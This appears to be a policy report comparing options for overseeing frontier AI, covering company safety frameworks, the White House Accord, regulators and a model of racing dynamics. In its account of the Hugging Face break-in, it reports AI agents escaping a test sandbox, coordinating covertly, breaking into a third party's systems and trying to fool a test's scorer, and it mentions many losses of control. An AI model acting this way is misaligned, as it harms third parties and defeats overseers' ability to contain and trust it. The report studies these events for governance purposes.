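# Who should oversee frontier AI: companies, great powers, national regulators or international bodies

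## What oversight of frontier AI involves and who could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources. Oversight means checking what those companies build, how they test it, and whether they keep their promises. Governments have not settled who should do this, and in late 2026 two approaches are in use. In one, companies check themselves under voluntary pledges, most recently the White House Accord that six US companies signed with President Trump in September. In the other, the United States and China control the technology through executive orders and talks with each other.

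The frontier of AI keeps moving, so legislators regulating it have to pick fixed thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more, according to McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Thresholds like these cover a handful of firms and exclude the many businesses that only use AI.

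Oversight breaks down into five tasks.

1. Set a standard. Someone decides what a company must do, for example which tests it runs before release or which safeguards a dangerous ability calls for.
2. Get information. Someone outside the team that built a model learns what it can do and what has gone wrong.
3. Judge it. Someone able to read the evidence decides whether the company met the standard.
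4. Compel a change. Someone can make the company stop, repair or withdraw a model when it would rather not.
5. Answer for the result. Whoever did the first four has to explain themselves to voters, a court or some other body that can penalise a bad job.

One body does not have to do all five tasks, but each task depends on the others. An inspector who finds a fault and can only publish it has to rely on the company's goodwill to fix it. An official with the power to shut a model down has to guess whether to use it if they cannot find out how the model behaves. Under self-governance, the company sets its own rules and decides whether it has kept them.

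### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents built on those models (AI systems that carry out a task through many steps of their own) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group EncodeAI, called it the first very big example of a highly capable model escaping and harming a third party. The incident is also unusually well documented, so it illustrates the five tasks well.

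Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, discovered it before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face's staff detected it and shut it down. The company disclosed it publicly on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had gone to law enforcement, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the hack had affected its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

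In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what those observations meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nobody with the authority to act on these warning signs had put them together.

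California law would not have required OpenAI to disclose what happened in its evaluation. SB 53 requires large developers to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days, but KQED reported that this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Congress has passed no law on what counts as an AI incident, who must report it or who investigates, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI filed such a report about a separate episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki, but the European Commission would not disclose when the report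 arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

In July, OpenAI was operating under its own standard. It had a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to run the monitors, because it leaves the content of the safeguards to the developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standard and has companies explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion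 in damage.

OpenAI invited outsiders to do the judging. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser and asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of their study, which show what an outside check consists of when the company under examination arranges it.

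Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI asked them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security damage went, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to help analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

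Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators also corrected the public account, which is a decent argument for giving outsiders access. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described models searching for the answers to a test. METR concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

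METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it acknowledged that the fear of discouraging future invitations had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, told OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. Commentators quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why the visit was so short and the scope so narrow. The visit was limited because OpenAI set the terms, and nobody else had that job under US federal law.

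OpenAI also held almost all the power to order a change. The company locked away the model most responsible, paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote clearer rules on who may stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Officials outside OpenAI could mostly only ask for information. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. Two House subcommittee leaders, one from each party, requested a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*. Members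 of Congress introduced one bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down and another that would require audits by government-accredited auditors. Washington had neither power in July. On 2 August, twenty days after the attack ended, the European Commission gained the power to investigate AI providers, order corrective measures and impose fines.

OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw its review. Casar got no answer he considered adequate when he asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, how the company had classified them under its safety framework, and whether it had told any government agency. A spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the company was in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A court may get fuller answers. California sued in November, and its complaint alleges that OpenAI told state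 investigators of more than 80 losses of control over its agents after making 27 public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Neither a few billionaires nor a handful of countries

People were dissatisfied with both existing arrangements before the July break-in. At an AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told national leaders and technology executives that a few states should not settle AI's future among themselves, and that it should not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires" either, as Malay Mail reported. He was as concerned about sharing the benefits of AI as about control of it, and asked for a $3 billion fund so that poorer countries would not be shut out.

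The political analyst Ian Bremmer made a more practical version of the argument on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted to the hack. "It can't just be the tech companies. It can't just be the US government," he said in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026). Startups in many places already use Chinese models because they are cheap and nearly as good, so rules that bind only American firms will miss a large part of the technology. Hugging Face's staff, for example, used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack after the safety filters on commercial frontier models blocked them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so no government can later withdraw access to it.

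The companies and the two great powers hold most of the knowledge and leverage that an overseer needs. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, and that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal treats whether firms or the state should govern AI as a question that is still open. Proposals for spreading oversight more widely therefore have to explain how the new overseers would get that knowledge and leverage.

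There are eight main candidates for overseeing frontier AI. Companies could continue to oversee themselves. A single great power, most plausibly the United States, could take charge. The United States and China could also agree to monitor each other, building on the AI safety talks they began in September 2026. A national regulator, here including the EU's AI Office, would apply published law to the companies in its territory. External auditors, which are organisations outside a company that examine its models or safeguards and report their findings, could do the inspecting, perhaps under government licence. Middle powers, which are states such as Canada, Germany and Singapore that have economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead in frontier AI, might pool their influence. In a multistakeholder body, researchers, companies and civil society groups would help governments make the rules.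 Finally, states could create an international agency to check that national regulators are doing their job.

### Discretion and published law

Great powers and regulators are both governments, but this report distinguishes them by how they act. A great power's executive decides case by case at its discretion, or uses its leverage to trade concessions with a rival, while a regulator acts under published law, which a company can read beforehand and contest in court. One government can do both. The EU has the economic size of a great power, but it acts as a regulator when the Commission enforces the AI Act.

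On 12 June 2026, the US administration used its discretion to suspend two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators complained of a "black-box" process and warned that customers who fear sudden cut-offs may switch to Chinese models. The standard itself can also be kept secret, which prevents outsiders from checking whether companies comply with it. Axios reported that the White House showed companies the final text of an AI framework at a meeting in early August but forbade them to scan or photograph it, so they were working largely from memory.

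The argument for executive discretion is that it lets governments act quickly. In June, Washington suspended two models without waiting for Congress, while the European Commission still could not fine anyone, even though the EU's AI rules had been in force for a year. But discretion also lets an executive choose not to act, and nobody could have predicted from the June suspension that officials would respond to a real break-in six weeks later by monitoring it.

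Published law is more predictable. A provider that breaks the AI Act knows it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But a law covers only what its drafters thought to include, as SB 53 showed in July. It also needs people to enforce it. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them on its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

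### Combining the candidates

Many people who want more oversight won't choose a single overseer. For example, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

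The Call for Control, a declaration that Finland and Norway initiated and that leaders of the EU and 20 countries backed on 21 September, divides oversight among companies, independent evaluators, governments and an international institution. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the signatories want companies to write safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and they want qualified independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share methods for reporting serious incidents. So far, the signatories propose only to explore the international institution, which would set standards, enable verification (checking whether a party is keeping an agreement, without taking its word for it) and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds, which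 are levels of measured ability that trigger extra duties or consultations.

This is sensible up to a point, because no candidate is good at all five tasks. But the July case also had an unplanned division of labour. Hugging Face raised the alarm, METR did much of the judging, and members of Congress asked awkward questions. METR could not trigger an order, however, and the members of Congress could not get the logs. A combination improves on that only if someone gives those who judge the right to trigger action by those who can compel it.

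Chatham House has a point when it argues that the present political economy of AI makes binding coordination on many aspects of its governance close to impossible, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis severe enough to break the resistance. The events of July evidently did not break it everywhere, since China and the United States, whose companies build most of the models in question, did not join the September declaration.

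## How AI companies oversee themselves

Frontier AI companies govern themselves mainly through safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver. Legislators drew on these frameworks when they wrote the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the White House Accord now supplements them.

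### From a threshold to a release

The frameworks all work roughly the same way. A company chooses a capability threshold, and staff test new models against it. If a model reaches or nears the threshold, they add safeguards and write down why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. Somebody senior then decides whether to release the model, and the company publishes an account of its reasoning. The companies differ most in who makes the decision and how much outsiders can see.

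The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers models that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the models could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth, which covers models that automate research, is the most exactly defined. Anthropic will treat a model as having crossed it if the model could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at up to about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the pace of progress. The second test still leaves room for argument, because someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI.

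Anthropic's own experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, from February 2026, is more than 100 pages long. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

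Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must get an external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In other cases, Anthropic aims to get an external review but must do so only if the trust asks. Anthropic also has some useful internal checks. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

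Anthropic can also rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to keep risks acceptably low regardless of what its competitors do.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for hacking, which Anthropic's policy lacks. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning. When a model reaches that, staff assess how close it is to the main threshold and draw up a response. If it reaches the main threshold, they must write a safety case (a structured argument that the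 model is safe enough to release), and the model can't be released until "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Google DeepMind doesn't say who makes the decisions under its framework. Its three-sentence description of its governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on Substack, welcomes other parts of the update but criticises this section as thin and the framework as too reliant on internal judgement. The decision-makers may also consider whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If one has, the framework treats the added risk of Google's release as likely to be low. Under Anthropic's policy, a decision that depends on this argument at least goes to the board.

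Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse of a model's hacking ability only when it releases the model outside the company. It has separate rules for high-risk internal use of models that might evade human control. Its policy would not have required the misuse safeguards for the internal test in which OpenAI's agents did their damage in July, though its rules for internal use might have applied.

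### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's treatment of a model called Astra in August and September 2026 shows how a company responds when it thinks one of its models has crossed a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

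Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, with no human help. The second is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. No federal law required the company to inform the administration. A White House official told reporters that it had done so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

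The precautions slowed OpenAI's work and raised its costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began monitoring every use of Astra with software tools and put its work on the model under its strictest security rules. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Some of these precautions were a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't all be attributed to Astra's threshold.

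On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, 27 days after the first warning. It strengthened the protections against harmful hacking, and had said it would limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

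OpenAI slowed down because a rule in its existing framework required it to. But the company also defined the threshold, ran the deciding evaluations and judged its own safeguards sufficient. If 27 days was too short, nobody outside the company had the authority to require more.

Relying on thresholds at all is also a problem. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, its top level of danger, and it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried out the attack therefore ran on models that OpenAI had rated as less dangerous. OpenAI has accepted that it needs to go beyond its current framework, and has said it will revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

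### The four layers of the White House Accord

The White House Accord began at Meta, one of the companies it covers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, got the idea from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it with President Trump at a White House lunch on 29 September.

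The commitments fit on one page and consist of four layers of checks, which Business Standard describes. The July break-in is a fair test of each layer.

Internal controls are the bottom layer. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also make sure that models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine points out that three of the six signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. Anthropic alone had reported four. In July, OpenAI left its monitors off during tests of hacking ability, which a company that took this commitment seriously would not do.

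An internal team checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any faults. A team with a clear duty to follow up might have acted on the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May, if senior managers had listened to it.

Under the accord, an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended. On paper, this would be more useful than METR's study of the July attack, which did not cover the company's safeguards. But each company still picks its own auditor, which raises doubts about the auditor's independence.

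The top layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find. Some companies already had a similar committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, oversaw the company's review of the July attack. The accord provides no authority above the committee, so it gives a director who disagrees with the chief executive about a release no regulator to appeal to.

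The commitments had no dates for two months, until the White House announced some on 3 December after the companies met the administration's AI task force. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the same day they will announce how they plan to introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

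These dates are an improvement, because reporters and members of Congress can now check whether each company has an auditor on 1 January. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor who starts work in December may also wait a month for the standards to judge the company by. The accord has no common testing method either, so two companies could pass quite different audits. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might help. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

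Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but didn't sign the accord, and neither did the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Six of the twelve developers on METR's list of companies with safety frameworks signed it.

The accord's greatest weakness is that nobody outside a company can use it to compel a change. It has no penalties, creates no new legal duties, and gives officials no power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not explain who would sit on it or what it could do. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

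Voluntary promises can have some legal force. After President Biden obtained similar pledges from AI companies in 2023, the legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce them. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive the public, which could include a company that advertises a safety promise and breaks it. The argument is strongest for specific promises. A company that has hired no auditor by the new year will plainly have missed a commitment, but proving that a company had failed to monitor its models properly would be much harder. The FTC would also have to choose to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, so he would be enforcing an arrangement that he helps to run.

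### The case for letting companies do it

Despite these gaps, a serious argument for self-governance is that a company's own staff can see unfinished models, training runs and internal logs, and know which results look strange. Outsiders start with much less knowledge. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR's investigators had to return twice. A regulator would need years to build comparable expertise and would be hiring from the same small pool of people as the companies.

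Companies can also change their rules quickly. OpenAI redesigned its monitoring and security within weeks of the July attack. A legislature could not have written those requirements in that time, and it would probably have specified the wrong ones if it had tried a year earlier. But companies can loosen their rules just as quickly.

The best evidence for self-governance is that companies have held back models they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of its hacking ability. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* notes that the model could, without human help, develop exploit chains, which are attacks that string several software flaws together. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their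 own software before attackers had a similar model. This head start was fairly short, because in June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's restraint was also voluntary. None of the four thresholds in its current policy concerns hacking, so a future chief executive could release a similar model without crossing any of them. OpenAI's decision on Astra was based on a written rule, so it is better evidence that frameworks can bind a company. But both cases involved hacking, where a careless release could produce victims within weeks. It's much less clear that a company would give up revenue over a danger that was slower to appear or harder to demonstrate.

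### Lessons from nuclear power

The US nuclear industry has used a more demanding kind of self-governance for over forty years. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and grade the plant's performance. INPO keeps the detailed reports confidential but tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant faces embarrassment in front of peers whose opinion matters to him. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

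The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked partly because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against every nuclear company. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. AI companies are in a somewhat similar position, since one company's disaster could lead to strict rules for the rest.

Peer pressure was sometimes not enough. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then harshly criticised the company's management, and the top executives left the next year. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on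 the regulator. Plant owners had good reason to listen to INPO's friendlier inspectors when the regulator could shut them down.

The White House Accord copies this arrangement's outside inspection and attention from the top of each company, but leaves out the parts that made it effective. The signatories have no shared inspectorate, no common scale for comparing themselves and no insurer that charges more for bad results. Most importantly, no regulator backs the auditors with legal authority to close a badly run laboratory. The administration did halt two Anthropic models in June, but it did so through a discretionary order unconnected to any failed inspection.

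Some of INPO's methods would also be hard to transfer to AI. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so their engineers could inspect each other's control rooms without gaining a competitive advantage. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's training methods would gain one. AI companies would probably need a neutral inspectorate with its own staff, which would look less like self-governance. INPO's record is therefore a good argument for industry inspection under a regulator, but a poor one for replacing the regulator.

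### What the companies want from governments

The companies don't claim that self-governance is enough. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers, decide which must make a case for the safety of their systems, and judge whether the case is adequate. If countries do this through national regulation, Anthropic wants them to align their standards so that developers have no reason to seek out the weakest. Google DeepMind is vaguer, but says some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as "a start".

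OpenAI has set out the most detailed plan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI development. It proposes a federal law based on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, protect unreleased models from theft and hire an independent auditor every year. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection, and companies that failed to comply would face enforceable consequences.

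The plan also gives a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that already tests some models by agreement with their developers. Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before releasing them to the public. CAISI would also certify independent organisations to periodically assess developers, including how they use powerful models internally and how far AI is speeding up its own development.

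This would be a big advance on the accord, because a public body would have a right to information and people the company had not chosen would do some of the judging. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would give companies that sell to the government a commercial reason to cooperate.

But the plan would not let the government block a release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but the developer would still decide. The evaluation would have a legal deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a slow agency could otherwise delay useful products indefinitely. That is a reasonable worry about a new and understaffed body, but the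 rule would also allow Congress to make the evaluations meaningless by refusing to fund CAISI, without repealing anything.

The proposed duty to report incidents also has a gap, because it covers only serious incidents "involving deployed models". OpenAI wrote this six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and on a plain reading the duty might not have applied to that break-in. The periodic assessments could have picked up the weak monitoring that let the agents escape, but they can't replace prompt incident reports.

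OpenAI wants states to give up some of their powers in return. Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, it would override state laws on the same frontier risks. A single national standard would be simpler for companies and arguably safer than a patchwork of state laws. But OpenAI also wants CAISI's duties to grow in stages. If Congress passed everything in one law, states might lose those powers immediately, before CAISI was ready to run the federal evaluations.

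The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a related objection. It said that the obligations listed in the blueprint actually form a sequence, and that the most important steps, including the risk evaluations, the audits and the limits on government purchasing, depend on preparations that OpenAI does not spell out.

The White House is currently asking less of AI companies than they say they would accept. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both pushed for government guardrails, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. When reporters asked Trump why the rules shouldn't be tougher, he said the chief executives "love" America.

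## Why competition weakens voluntary limits

Frontier AI companies could adopt most of the rules they recommend to governments without waiting for a law. They hold back for two main reasons. First, most of the harm from a serious AI accident would be an externality, meaning it would fall on people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to pay to prevent it. Second, caution takes time, and a careful company may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

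### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. A company is deciding whether to run a safety test on a new model. The test costs $50 million and delays the release, which brings a 30 percent chance of losing a lead worth $1 billion. It also cuts the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. The accident would cost society $100 billion, of which $10 billion would fall on the company.

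The company expects the test to save it $200 million, which is two percent of $10 billion. It expects the test to cost $350 million, which is the $50 million bill plus a 30 percent chance of losing $1 billion, so it skips the test.

| Situation | Company's expected saving | Company's expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company decides alone | $200 million | $350 million | Skips the test |
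| Every rival must run the same test | $200 million | $50 million | Runs the test |
| The company must pay for the whole harm | $2 billion | $350 million | Runs the test |

The company in this example isn't reckless, since it would run the test voluntarily if it thought the chance of losing its lead was below 15 percent. But its decision to skip the test is bad for everybody else. If the company loses its lead, a rival gains one, so most of that $300 million isn't a cost to society. Running the test would cost society about $50 million and avoid $2 billion of expected harm.

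Both remedies have limits. A common rule leaves the problem in place if a serious rival escapes it, for example by operating from another country. Liability works only if a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. The company also has to know roughly how much the test would reduce the risk, and in practice nobody can give a figure, such as two percentage points, with much confidence.

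### A model of the race

Rivalry can lead to dangerous behaviour even when the competitors would suffer the harm themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which no outcome is worse for the teams than a disaster, and finds that they often cut corners on safety anyway.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as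 a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, they don't cut safety at all.

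More rivals in a race weaken voluntary limits further because each team has a smaller chance of winning. A team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness but gains as much as before by cutting corners.

More information usually makes things worse too, which is less obvious. When teams know their own capability, the weak ones take risks to catch up. When everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap between the top two teams. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that gap divided by *e*, up to the maximum of 1, so it is only as careful as its lead allows. Putting μ = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

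| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If enmity (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5, the 60 percent figure drops to 20 percent. The results about rivals and information also have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against a large field. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

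The model leaves out a lot by assuming a single race with a single winner, in which more safety always means less speed. Real companies release one AI model after another and can respond to their rivals. The result about information concerns capability, so it isn't an argument against showing an inspector how well a company guards its AI models. But companies publish test scores with every release, which puts them fairly close to the case where everyone knows who is ahead.

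### How well companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on the commitments they made to President Biden's White House from 2023 onwards. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence of compliance by the end of 2024.

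The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero on this, including Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the White House Accord this year.

A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the 16 also build few models of their own. Competition doesn't explain the scores well either, since the six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, are competing hard with one another. But none of the eight commitments required a company to delay a model, so the study provides little evidence about whether companies keep promises that could make them lose a lead.

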